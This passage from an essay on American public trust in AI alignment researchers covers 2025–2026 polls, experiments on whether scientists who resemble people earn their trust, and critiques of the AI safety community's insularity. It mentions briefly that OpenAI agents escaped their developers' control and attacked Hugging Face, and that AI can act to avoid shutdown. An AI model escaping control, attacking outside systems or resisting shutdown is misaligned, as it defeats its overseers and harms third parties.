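The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) comes closest to comparing trust in researchers with trust in companies. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, interviewers asked 2,000 US adults whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. AI researchers at universities and non-profits were among the leading choices, as were international bodies, and one person in five trusted nobody. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, so it has a stake in the results.

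Most other recent polls are about AI companies, regulation or the technology itself, and people can have strong views on all of those without having any opinion of the researchers.

### Whom people would turn to for guidance

The institute reports that 69% named AI researchers or international bodies among the sources they would trust most, and that far fewer named companies or their leaders. The 69% appears to include people who named an international body but no researchers, so the share who named researchers is probably lower.

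The question also produced only a ranking, which doesn't measure how much people trust anyone on the list. Someone who thinks little of university researchers and even less of companies would still choose the researchers. Walter and colleagues found that Americans rated AI scientists' credibility near the middle of the scale, which could still put them first if the other groups were rated lower.

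University researchers did well in such comparisons before most people had used a chatbot. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) describes a survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI. Half the respondents trusted university researchers to build AI, and 49% trusted the US military. Most respondents probably knew little about either group's AI work and relied on the groups' general reputations. The 2025 result may also reflect the reputation of universities more than public knowledge of safety research.

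The answer options didn't separate alignment researchers from other people who work on AI. "AI researchers at universities" covers people who make models more capable as well as people who study how to control them. The closest option for alignment researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic was "AI company executives and engineers". The survey therefore can't show whether people would trust a researcher less after she moved from a university to a company, a common career move in this field.

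Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) also tested respondents' knowledge of current AI with 16 questions, on which 24% scored high, 61% moderate and 15% low. High scorers trusted university researchers, but 26% trusted nobody. Moderate scorers trusted university researchers and international bodies. Low scorers trusted company executives and engineers as much as researchers at universities and non-profits. They were also the only group whose first choice to decide how advanced AI should be developed was the companies developing it.

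The test partly measured agreement with safety researchers, so the results do not establish that people come to distrust AI companies as they learn about AI. Respondents earned points for saying that AI can already deceive people and that it can already act to avoid being shut down. A person who had read safety research and believed it would outscore an equally well-read sceptic. This may help explain why 79% of high scorers, but only 48% of low scorers, called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

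Low scorers may also have had weaker opinions in general, since they were less likely to accept reasons on either side. For example, 68% of them thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers.

People who had never used AI were the most likely to trust nobody, at 35%. The figure was 31% among people who said they had no knowledge of AI, and 30% among those who were very concerned about its long-term impact. Very concerned people have the most reason to want expert guidance, yet they were more likely than average to reject every source offered. This suggests that public alarm may not lead to trust in the researchers who raise it.

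People who opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions trusted university researchers for guidance, and so did people who wanted development to go ahead.

### How the sponsor and the wording could have mattered

The Future of Life Institute calls the results "a clear mandate" for policymakers and industry to proceed cautiously. A sponsor with that aim could influence a survey through its choice of questions and what respondents read before answering.

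Respondents first read descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. In the description of superhuman AI, they read that many AI researchers think expert-level AI could lead to it within months or even weeks, that supporters expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks. Respondents considered both sides, rating 13 possible benefits and 12 possible risks across the two kinds of AI.

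Question order could still have affected the answers about trust. The trust question comes at the end of Bryson Gillette's report. If it also came at the end of the questionnaire, people chose their sources of guidance just after considering extinction and uncontrollable machines. AI researchers might have seemed more relevant then than if people had been thinking about chatbots and homework.

A university survey from the same month found more mixed attitudes. Eom and colleagues questioned 2,519 adults between 7 and 16 October 2025, first describing AI to them with examples such as self-driving cars and photo apps. About 49% rated AI as highly risky for society, but only 27% agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits, and 50% disagreed. In the institute's survey, 64% said superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only once it could be made safe and controllable.

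The sponsor may explain some of that contrast, but the two surveys also asked about different things, and a person can like an app that recognises faces while opposing an AI system that outmanoeuvres every human organisation.

To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster has to try different versions of a question on similar people. The AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, partly did this in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, asked several questions in more than one version, and presented most policy options alongside the strongest objection to them. Voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. However, they came from opt-in panels, which may not be representative, and careful wording can't correct for that.

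Neutral wording may change the numbers only a little. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found slightly lower support on one question than other pollsters had, and suggested that its more neutral framing might be why.

Changing the subject of the question can matter much more, as polls on AI companies illustrate. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 82% of voters in an earlier AI Policy Institute poll did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. In April 2025, Pew reported that 59% of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

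The pollsters asked different questions, so their figures are weak evidence that companies regained a good deal of trust and then lost it. The 2023 question was about executives regulating AI, which someone could oppose while thinking their products are safe. Pew asked about companies, and Quinnipiac asked about the people in charge of them, who may be less popular than the companies.

### What pollsters found in autumn 2026

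Four national polls came out within three weeks of each other, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and while company leaders were calling for a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over the four days to 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. About 55% thought a slowdown would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad. Asked which mattered more, 73% chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

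In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 45% of respondents had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", and 3% had a lot. About 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, the danger that alignment research mainly addresses.

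In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Because the question mentioned this tradeoff, the figure is stronger evidence of support than simple agreement that safety matters. 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

According to 최's Korean news report, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, the poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September and found that 81% put safety ahead of innovation, although 69% also thought it important to stay competitive with China.

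In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed about right and 8% thought it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (8 October 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

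In May, an Economist/YouGov poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) put the share at 71%. The later figure of 64% doesn't mean that Americans had calmed down, because pollsters recruit different people and offer them different answer choices, which could easily produce a seven-point gap.

Two of the September polls differed by even more on similar questions. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought it was having a negative impact on society. About 13% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion, but half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or didn't answer. Many people may have no settled view and choose a side only when pressed.

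### Worry, distrust of companies, support for rules and trust in researchers

Headlines often treat these four attitudes as one mood. The table shows which poll measured each of them.

| Attitude | Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Could future AI threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Worry and distrust of companies together | Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026, in The Straits Times | Have AI companies gone far enough to prevent serious harm? | 73% worried that they have not |
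| Distrust of companies | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | 74% not so much or not at all |
| Support for rules | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards? | 86% in favour |
| Support for government action | AP-NORC, 2026, in the Los Angeles Times | How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important |
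| Trust in researchers | Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Whom do you trust most for guidance on AI safety? | University researchers among the leading choices, 20% trust nobody |

Only the last row concerns researchers, and it is a year older than the rest.

People can support regulating AI without worrying much about it. In its 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life, while 70% thought it should be regulated. For both estimates to be right, at least 42% of adults must have held both views. They may have thought of AI regulation as they do food inspection, which people support without worrying about every meal.

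Distrust of company leaders is weak evidence of distrust in the researchers they employ. Someone might distrust a chief executive because he profits from the product, but trust a researcher there who publicly criticises the company. Another person might distrust both, assuming that anyone on the payroll will defend the company. Both people would tell Quinnipiac that they had no trust in the leaders.

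Quinnipiac asked about "independent" standards without naming a body to set them. In the Bryson Gillette survey, people most wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to decide how advanced AI is developed. Those answers suggest a role for alignment researchers, since any such body would need people who understand how to test a model. But many of these researchers work for the companies the standards would apply to, and the public might not accept them as independent.

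Many Americans don't trust elected politicians on AI either. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither major party on the issue, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it.

Britain had a similar gap between support for rules and confidence in the government in 2023. Axios cites a survey in which 62% of British adults wanted laws and regulations on AI. A KPMG study of 17 countries, also cited by Axios and published that February, put confidence in governments' ability to regulate AI at 45% in the UK, 47% in Japan and 49% in the United States, compared with 60% in Singapore, 70% in India and 86% in China. The Chinese figure is hard to compare with the others because people there may hesitate to criticise their government to a pollster. The study is also old by the standards of AI, and these figures measure confidence in governments, so they don't show whether the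 British trust AI researchers more than Americans do.

Polls about trust in AI systems are even less direct evidence of whom Americans trust about AI safety. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US citizens between 31 March and 2 April. It found that 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% trusted it not much or not at all. As with Annenberg's item on unintended consequences, people who believe alignment researchers' warnings would be more likely to give the distrustful answer.

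### Whether the summer's incidents changed opinion

The autumn polls followed weeks of news about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. Pollsters can tell whether the results were a reaction to that news only if they asked the same question before and after it.

The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 55% of them said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, 53% said so. The share who expected more good than harm was 34% both times. The two polls had margins of error of 3.3 and 3.5 points, which gives a margin of about 4.8 points for the difference between their results, so a two-point change could easily be chance.

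The larger change came well before the attack on Hugging Face. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55%.

Reuters/Ipsos polls found that the share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the pollsters first asked in March. Each poll has a margin of error of around three points, so the latest rise could be chance. It could also reflect later events, such as the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher, but it can't show how people first reacted to the attack, because the August poll was already after it.

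The Annenberg Public Policy Center provides a better baseline for the months before the news. It surveyed 1,241 people both in February–March and between 16 June and 19 July, finishing before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Across the full samples, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it went from 65% to 68%. Neither change was statistically significant. Opinion on these broad questions was fairly steady before the news, and Quinnipiac's polling suggests it was about as steady afterwards.

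Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who opposed a data centre in their community rose from 65% in March to 72% in September, a change too large to put down to chance alone. But Annenberg had already recorded a rise from 49% to 61% between its two rounds. In March, most opponents in Quinnipiac's poll also gave electricity costs and water use as reasons, which could explain their opposition without a rogue AI agent.

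The repeated questions may be too broad to measure what the incidents changed. Someone could become much more afraid of losing control of AI and still expect it to help with their work next week. Quinnipiac's September question about human survival would measure that fear better, but the poll gives no earlier figure for it. September's 73% doesn't show that concern fell after March, when 80% said they were concerned about AI in general, because the September question was about a much more specific danger.

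None of the repeated questions was about trust in researchers. The attack might have raised that trust, because it resembled what safety researchers had warned about, or lowered it, because some of those researchers worked at the company whose agents escaped. Steady opinions about AI's effect on daily life don't rule out either change.

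## Experiments on whether closeness to scientists raises trust

Polls measure trust in groups of strangers, so they can't show whether someone would trust an alignment researcher more after getting to know her. The closest research is on doctors, dietitians and scientists in other fields. It gives fairly good evidence that some people prefer advice from scientists who resemble them, and much weaker evidence about the effect of knowing a scientist personally.

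### Three ways closeness could build trust

One way closeness can raise trust is through direct knowledge of a person's character. Someone who has been friends with a researcher for ten years knows whether she admits mistakes and whether she talks about her work the same way in private as in public. Another is vouching, in which someone you already trust tells you that the researcher is honest and good at her job. Hardwig found his cardiologist this way. The last is perceived similarity. You notice that a scientist shares your religion or grew up in a town like yours, and you conclude that she probably cares about people like you.

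Getting to know a scientist personally takes years. Someone else can vouch for the scientist in one short conversation, but only if they know the scientist or know someone who does. A photograph and a few lines of biography are enough to show people that a scientist is similar to them, so they can feel close to someone they will never meet.

Similarity is also the worst guide to whether a scientist deserves trust. An old friend has probably seen how the researcher behaves when honesty is against her interests. A shared religion or home town reveals very little about that, and some fraudsters exploit this by looking for victims in their own churches. Yet similarity may matter most to people who know nothing else about a scientist. *Explaining polarized trust in scientists* (2024) notes that stereotypes strongly influence judgments when people know little about someone, and that many people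 know scientists only from the news.

### Whether people trust scientists who resemble them

*Representation in science and trust in scientists in the USA* (Druckman, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2025) starts from the finding that, for half a century, Americans who are female, Black, religious, rural, poorer or less educated have tended to trust scientists less than other Americans do. Those groups are also under-represented among scientists. According to Northeastern University's *Trust in science is low among minorities for a reason*, about 66% of the scientific workforce is male, compared with half of the population, and 92% is from non-rural areas, compared with 80% of the population.

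The partisan gap has been much less stable. *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* found that it reversed over the same period, as low-trust groups switched parties. This makes it more plausible that the demographic differences have causes other than partisanship.

To test whether similarity affects trust, Druckman and his co-authors ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between profiles with randomly varied attributes. In the preprint, a nationally representative sample of 1,120 people each made ten choices between two scientists whose advice on taking a vaccine they might follow, or between two doctors they might have as their own. The profiles varied in experience, gender, race, religiosity, type of university, class background and rural or urban upbringing.

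The researchers then compared each scientist's profile with the respondent on every attribute except experience, which they recorded only as a lot or a little. For example, if the respondent was a religious Black man, a religious white male scientist matched him on gender and religiosity, while a secular Black male scientist matched him on gender and race. When both scientists matched the respondent on an attribute, it gave neither an advantage.

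| Attribute of the profile | Approximate change in the chance that a respondent chose it |
|---|---|
| High rather than low experience | 25 points |
| Same race as the respondent | 9.5 points |
| Same religiosity | 7.5 points |
| Same gender | 4.5 points |
| Same rural or urban upbringing | 3 points |
| Same educational or class background | No meaningful effect |

No single similarity raised a scientist's chance of being chosen nearly as much as experience did, but the effects added up. Each additional match raised the chance by about 4 percentage points on average, or about 24 points for all six. At that rate, a novice who matched a respondent on everything would be chosen about as often as an experienced scientist who matched on nothing. That should worry anyone who wants people to trust the right scientists, because experience is at least some evidence of competence.

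The averages also combine people who cared about similarity with people who didn't. Women, Black and Hispanic people, rural residents and lower-class respondents clearly preferred scientists like themselves more strongly than their better-represented counterparts did. Men, for example, were largely indifferent to a scientist's gender. But some well-represented groups also preferred scientists like themselves. Non-religious people preferred a non-religious scientist more strongly than religious people preferred a religious one, and educated people favoured scientists whose education matched theirs.

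In the published paper, Druckman and colleagues report that members of the less trusting groups saw more benevolence in scientists who shared their characteristics and, in most cases, more integrity. Seyd lists both among the four judgements that make up trust. Perceived benevolence is a natural explanation for their preference for such scientists, particularly when the choice is about their own health. But people who already prefer a scientist for another reason may also rate her as more benevolent, so the ratings alone don't prove that perceived benevolence caused the preference.

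People can prefer one scientist to another without changing their opinion of scientists in general. The experiment also asked respondents to rate their general trust in scientists from 0 to 100 before and after the ten choices. Trust rose with the number of matches a person happened to see, especially among women, Black people and religious people. Trust in pharmaceutical companies did not, which suggests that respondents weren't just giving higher ratings to everything. Because the profiles were random, existing differences between respondents probably don't explain the result. However, respondents gave the second rating soon after reading about imaginary scientists, and the effect may not have lasted.

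Under-representation can't fully explain low trust, even in the United States. The University of Rochester's *When people see themselves in science, they trust it more* reports that Asian Americans had high trust in scientists regardless of representation. The international evidence fits the explanation even less well. In the survey behind *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, women and religious people trusted scientists more than men and non-religious people did, the opposite of the American pattern. Men outnumber women among researchers in most countries, so being in the minority evidently doesn't always reduce trust.

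The experiment is good evidence that similarity affects whom some Americans choose to trust. No participant met a scientist or heard about one from a friend, so the experiment did not test whether either would raise trust.

### What surveys show about knowing a scientist

Surveys offer more evidence on familiarity, though they seldom measure friendship. *Trust and Mistrust in Americans’ Views of Scientific Experts* (Funk, Hefferon and colleagues, 2019) reports a Pew survey of 4,464 US adults. About half answered questions about doctors, dietitians and environmental health specialists, and the rest about researchers in the same three areas. Among people who said they knew a lot about what dietitians do, 63% thought that the information dietitians give is usually or always fair and accurate. Only 27% of people who said they knew nothing about dietitians' work thought so.

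The 36-point gap is large, and Pew found the same tendency for other groups. But the news was the most common source of familiarity with medical researchers. About 70% of adults knew something about them from news reports, while 27% did because they knew one (Pew Research Center, 2019, full survey results). Most people who felt familiar with these researchers must have become so without meeting any.

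Comparing the six groups gets a little closer to the effect of acquaintance.

| Group | Adults who know about the group through someone in it | Adults who think the group gives fair and accurate information all or most of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 65% | 48% |
| Dietitians | 41% | 47% |
| Medical researchers | 27% | 32% |
| Environmental researchers | 21% | 35% |
| Environmental health specialists | 18% | 35% |
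| Nutrition researchers | 16% | 24% |

The groups that more people know personally also tend to be more trusted. The two environmental groups fit the pattern well, since similar shares of people knew someone in each and the public trusted them equally. Still, six groups are very few, and doctors and dietitians differ from researchers in other ways. They treat individual patients, so a respondent may have been rating the care she received. (The 65% who knew about doctors through someone they knew is also lower than the 5 in 6 that the earlier estimate gives on the assumption of random acquaintances, so real social circles probably fall short of that assumption.)

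None of this shows that familiarity causes trust. People who think well of dietitians are more likely to read about them or consult one, in which case trust comes first. Education could increase both, and so could temperament, since a cynical person might avoid experts and also think little of them. In Connecticut Public (2019), John Besley, who studies public opinion about science at Michigan State University, wondered how much of the weakness in Pew's results was about scientists and how much was "a general distrust of everybody".

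Another reason for caution about the 27% is that people who know nothing about dietitians have no grounds for thinking that dietitians are usually accurate. A low figure among such people may reflect a lack of trust, in Seyd's sense, more than active distrust. If so, familiarity might help people form an opinion without making it favourable, and it could reduce trust in a field with something to hide.

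Familiarity was also less closely related to views about scientists' openness and accountability. For each of the six groups, no more than 19% of adults thought its members were open about conflicts of interest with industry all or most of the time. This included doctors, even though 65% of adults knew one.

Pew asked the same respondents whether they knew someone in a profession and how much they trusted it, so its data would allow a more direct comparison. In Sweden, Bergman, Bohlin and Brounéus (2021) found that people who know someone working in research were more interested in research, followed research news more often and were more likely to consider a research career than people who don't. These are all signs of interest, and a person can be interested in scientists without trusting them. The people who know researchers may also have been more interested to begin with, because many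 of them made their friends at universities.

These surveys are weak evidence that personal acquaintance raises trust. In a better test, researchers would recruit people who had never met a scientist in the field and randomly assign half of them to spend several evenings with one. Some months later, they would measure trust in that scientist and, separately, in her colleagues. With about 400 people in each group, the study would have a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, usually considered small. It would need more people if each scientist met many of them, because one likeable or boring scientist could affect dozens of answers.

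### Why short messages failed

It would be much easier to send people a message than to arrange a friendship with a scientist. Vukašin Gligorić, Gerben van Kleef and Bastiaan Rutjens tested whether messages could raise American conservatives' trust in scientists. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025) was a Registered Report, which means a journal reviewed the plan and agreed to publish the results, whatever they were, before the researchers collected their data. The study had 7,800 participants, and none of the five messages it tested raised conservatives' trust.

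*Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants rated the credibility and trustworthiness of scientists from four of 35 occupations on a 7-point scale. Conservatives were randomly assigned to a control group or to receive one of five messages. Two messages relied on similarity, either presenting scientists as sharing conservative values such as patriotism or introducing conservative scientists. Two others came closer to vouching, either describing prominent conservatives who trust science or suggesting that support for science is normal among conservatives. The fifth was about science's economic benefits.

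Conservatives who received a message did not trust scientists significantly more than the control group did. The messages worked no better or worse on people who identified strongly as conservatives. Conservatives' trust had room to rise, since the most conservative participants averaged 4.93 out of 7, compared with 5.75 for the most liberal.

Vouching may be far less persuasive in a written message than in person. If my sister recommends a surgeon, I can ask how she knows him, and I know she will have to face me if he turns out to be incompetent. A participant can't question a famous conservative who appears in a message, and whoever wrote the message chose him because he agreed with it. The participant can also accept that a particular scientist is conservative and treat him as an exception. And people learn about someone's character directly by watching how they behave over time, which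 none of the messages could let participants do.

Gligorić told Dolan that change probably requires "more sustained engagement, perhaps through dialogue or repeated exposure". In AlphaGalileo's *Conservative Americans consistently distrust science* (2025), Rutjens calls for interventions "that make science truly personal". They may be right, but they didn't test either idea, and a message's failure to raise trust isn't evidence that a relationship with a scientist would raise it.

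Their result is hard to reconcile with the rise in general trust that Druckman and his co-authors found when people saw more scientists like themselves. But the two studies used different kinds of similarity, and a scientist's race or gender may suggest goodwill in a way that his politics doesn't. Seeing ten profiles may also have a larger effect than seeing one message, and comparing the same person's ratings before and after can reveal smaller changes than comparing separate groups. The larger study seems the better guide to what a short publicity campaign would achieve, because it tested messages against a control group. It can't rule out an effect on people who distrust scientists for reasons unrelated to politics.

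Short messages can also lower trust. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports an experiment in which some participants learned that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this became slightly less likely to consider US scientists well informed and unbiased, while Biden supporters' opinions of scientists did not change significantly. It may be easier to signal to people that scientists oppose their side than that scientists support it.

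### What carries over to alignment research

The field is too small for many people to know one of its researchers personally. If each of the roughly 600 technical safety staff counted in 2025 got to know ten new people well every year, they would reach 6,000 people a year, or about 1 in 57,000 Americans if all 6,000 lived in the United States. These friendships would not change the results of a national poll, though they might be worthwhile for other reasons, such as showing researchers how their arguments sound to outsiders.

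Vouching could reach more people than direct acquaintance with researchers, because one person who knows a researcher well might be the trusted friend of dozens of people who don't. Campaigns that recruit local messengers depend on something similar. But a pastor or family doctor who has never met an alignment researcher can offer little beyond his own reputation. A friend who works in AI is a more obvious person to ask, but even that friend often can't vouch for alignment researchers, since many of the AI experts in Field's survey barely knew of the alignment problem.

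That leaves similarity, which can work without a meeting, so one television interview could reach millions of viewers. Alignment researchers are poorly placed to use it with much of the public because most have university degrees and they are concentrated in a few expensive cities. The conjoint experiment suggests that some of these differences matter little. A match on education or class had no meaningful effect overall, and a shared rural or urban upbringing added only about 3 points. Race and religiosity mattered more, so having a wider range of researchers in public roles might somewhat raise trust among groups that now have little of it.

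Those estimates come from choices about vaccines and doctors, where people want an adviser who cares about them personally. A warning that AI could escape human control is addressed to everyone, so that kind of care might matter less. It could also matter more, since people have almost no other way to judge such a warning. In either case, I don't expect the percentages to carry over to AI.

 

Many alignment researchers work for AI companies, and knowing one personally does little to ease concerns about industry funding. In the Pew survey that Funk and colleagues report, 58% of adults said they trust findings less when an industry group paid for the research. Safford and Whitmore, in *How should scientists act?*, found that about 81% of 769 people polled in Maine worried that sponsors influence scientific results. Someone who knows an OpenAI researcher to be honest still has reason to worry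 about which results the company lets her publish. In the Pew survey, 57% said they trust findings more when the data are public, and 52% said the same of findings reviewed by an independent committee. Neither measure depends on knowing a scientist, though people may misjudge what would change their minds.

*Psychological distance to science* describes a scale that measures how remote people find science. One statement on the scale is that science focuses mainly on the distant future. People who found science more remote were less likely to accept climate science, vaccination and several other areas of research, even after the researchers controlled for demographics, ideology and knowledge. Alignment researchers' largest claims are about systems that don't exist yet, so those claims may seem remote even to someone who likes the researcher making them.

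Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2024), in *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*, surveyed 2,780 Americans and found that perceived morality and competence were the most important predictors of trust. Over ten years, a friend can learn a good deal about a researcher's morality, but her competence at forecasting is much harder to observe because the events haven't happened yet. She may be honest about what she expects advanced AI to do and still be wrong.

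## Studies of the AI safety community as a closed network

Social scientists, journalists and some AI safety researchers describe the field as an insular community, one that mainly trains, funds, reviews and befriends its own members. A friend is well placed to judge whether an alignment researcher is honest, but many alignment researchers' friends also work on AI. People inside such a community have plenty of evidence about whom to trust, but little of it is visible to outsiders.

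### How Ahmed and colleagues describe the community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in the journal First Monday in 2024. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future, have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its epistemic culture is how members produce knowledge in practice, including what they accept as evidence and how they decide whom to believe.

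In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed about how the project began. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had noticed a tight-knit group outside mainstream AI research. In 2022, FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the group, and she wanted to see what effect the money would have. In a podcast interview, Overthink's *Episode 101*, she says the team started with his grant-making body, the FTX Future Fund. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) classes the study as an ethnography, a method based on closely observing what a group does.

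Ahmed and her colleagues describe four channels through which the community develops and spreads its ideas:

- online community-building, which consists of web forums and career advice;
- forecasting, in which members estimate when advanced AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be;
- research papers on AI safety, many of which first appear on the forums;
- prize competitions, in which a sponsor offers money for the best work on a question it has chosen.

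The channels reinforce one another. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and discovers the forums. She later builds language models at a company and reads safety papers from the same forums in her spare time. Her choices are ordinary, but the people who taught her about the risk, advised her on a career and now comment on her ideas may all belong to one community.

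In *aog's Shortform*, a forum post, aog suspects that many people's views on when human-level AI will arrive come more from social networks and popular writing than from independent reasoning. If so, a layperson who treats ten forecasts of human-level AI within a few years as ten independent pieces of evidence is overcounting, because Goldman's arithmetic implies that the tenth forecast adds almost nothing to the first. According to aog, most people in any field get their worldviews this way.

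The study describes how the community works, but it can't show that the community is unusually closed. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so they had nothing to compare it with. The paper also had sympathetic reviewers. The editors of the special issue in which it appeared told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's work, and that reviewers elsewhere had objected to how critical some of the papers were. One of the editors, Jacob Metcalf, called the thinking behind the movement an "anti-human ideology". The study's description of the community may still be accurate, but like-minded colleagues reviewed one another's work, much as critics say happens in AI safety.

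Members of the community seem to have said little in direct reply. On one forum, the only substantive comment on the abstract and introduction was that the main finding was hard to pick out. Several members have discussed the charge of insularity, though, and some accept it.

### What safety researchers say about it themselves

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked whether the field had made any big mistakes, eight said it was too insular. The other nine didn't necessarily disagree, because the conversations varied and not everyone discussed the subject.

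Of the eight, two thought safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss people in AI ethics, who study present harms such as bias, although both groups want independent audits and tests before release. Two wanted more contact with universities, and two said the field undervalued other disciplines. Another two objected to jargon such as "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, which can make the field sound like a cult. Holly Elmore, who favours taking the subject to the public, suspected that the insularity was deliberate. She recalled people in the field complaining that too many newcomers were stupid or irrational.

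Some of the other answers relate more directly to trust. Three people said the community was too close to the leading AI companies, whose researchers may want their employer to win and whose contracts limit what they can say. Four thought members deferred too much to a few leading thinkers. Richard Ngo worried that the field seeks power by raising a lot of money, pursuing influence in companies and governments, and favouring people who already worry about AI for jobs and grants. He might defend any one of these activities, but a layperson who sees them together can't tell whether the field is motivated by concern for humanity or a desire for influence.

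People have little to gain by criticising their own field, so these admissions carry some weight. However, the sample was only 17 people, all of whom took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. One of them was a founder of FAR.AI, the safety non-profit that published the results. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation that many interviewees criticised.

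### Money, jobs and friendships

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, documents the ties in more detail. Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the grant-makers the article discusses. This gives readers some reason to be wary of what the article says in the community's defence, but its criticisms go against its funder's interests.

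US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most non-profits in the field turn to donors who already worry about advanced AI. These donors very often have strong ties to effective altruism. Between January 2024 and the article's publication, Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $205 million to groups working on the subject. The same small group of donors also funds much of the training of new researchers. A researcher who doubted that advanced AI was dangerous would probably find few of these donors interested in her work.

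The field may now depend less on these donors. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that public money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as governments in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere began to pay for safety work. Investors also put about $268 million into safety start-ups. The investors expect a return, which gives those start-ups a different reason to overstate their results.

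It is harder to show that funders decide what researchers study. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer models, is misguided. He attributes the surge to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". But *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, and finds that the field received about 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. The grant-makers therefore seem a less likely cause, though Anthropic's leaders may still have started the trend, since the company pays for its own research.

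Members also befriend and date one another. Transformer reports that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without a handful of close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. The article points out that academics often marry each other too. But safety researchers may have to judge whether a partner's employer is endangering the public, which physicists seldom have to do.

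METR is a good example, because outsiders rely on it to test the most capable models and it later investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Transformer describes these connections:

- METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies.
- It hired other staff from Coefficient Giving, from Longview Philanthropy, another funder linked to effective altruism, and from 80,000 Hours.
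- Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.
- When the article appeared, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and his wife was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

A journalist who wants a second opinion on a company's safety claims might ask METR, the government centre and a major grant-maker in the field. These three sources are less independent than they appear, because some of the people involved have worked together and two of them are married.

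None of this shows that METR has ever softened a finding. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handle these conflicts in good faith. Having worked at a company also helps an evaluator know which records to ask for. But laypeople, unlike METR's colleagues, can't judge whether friendship has affected a report, so they have to rely on cruder signs, such as whether the company could have blocked publication and whether METR has published results that the company disliked.

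### What researchers gain and lose by skipping peer review

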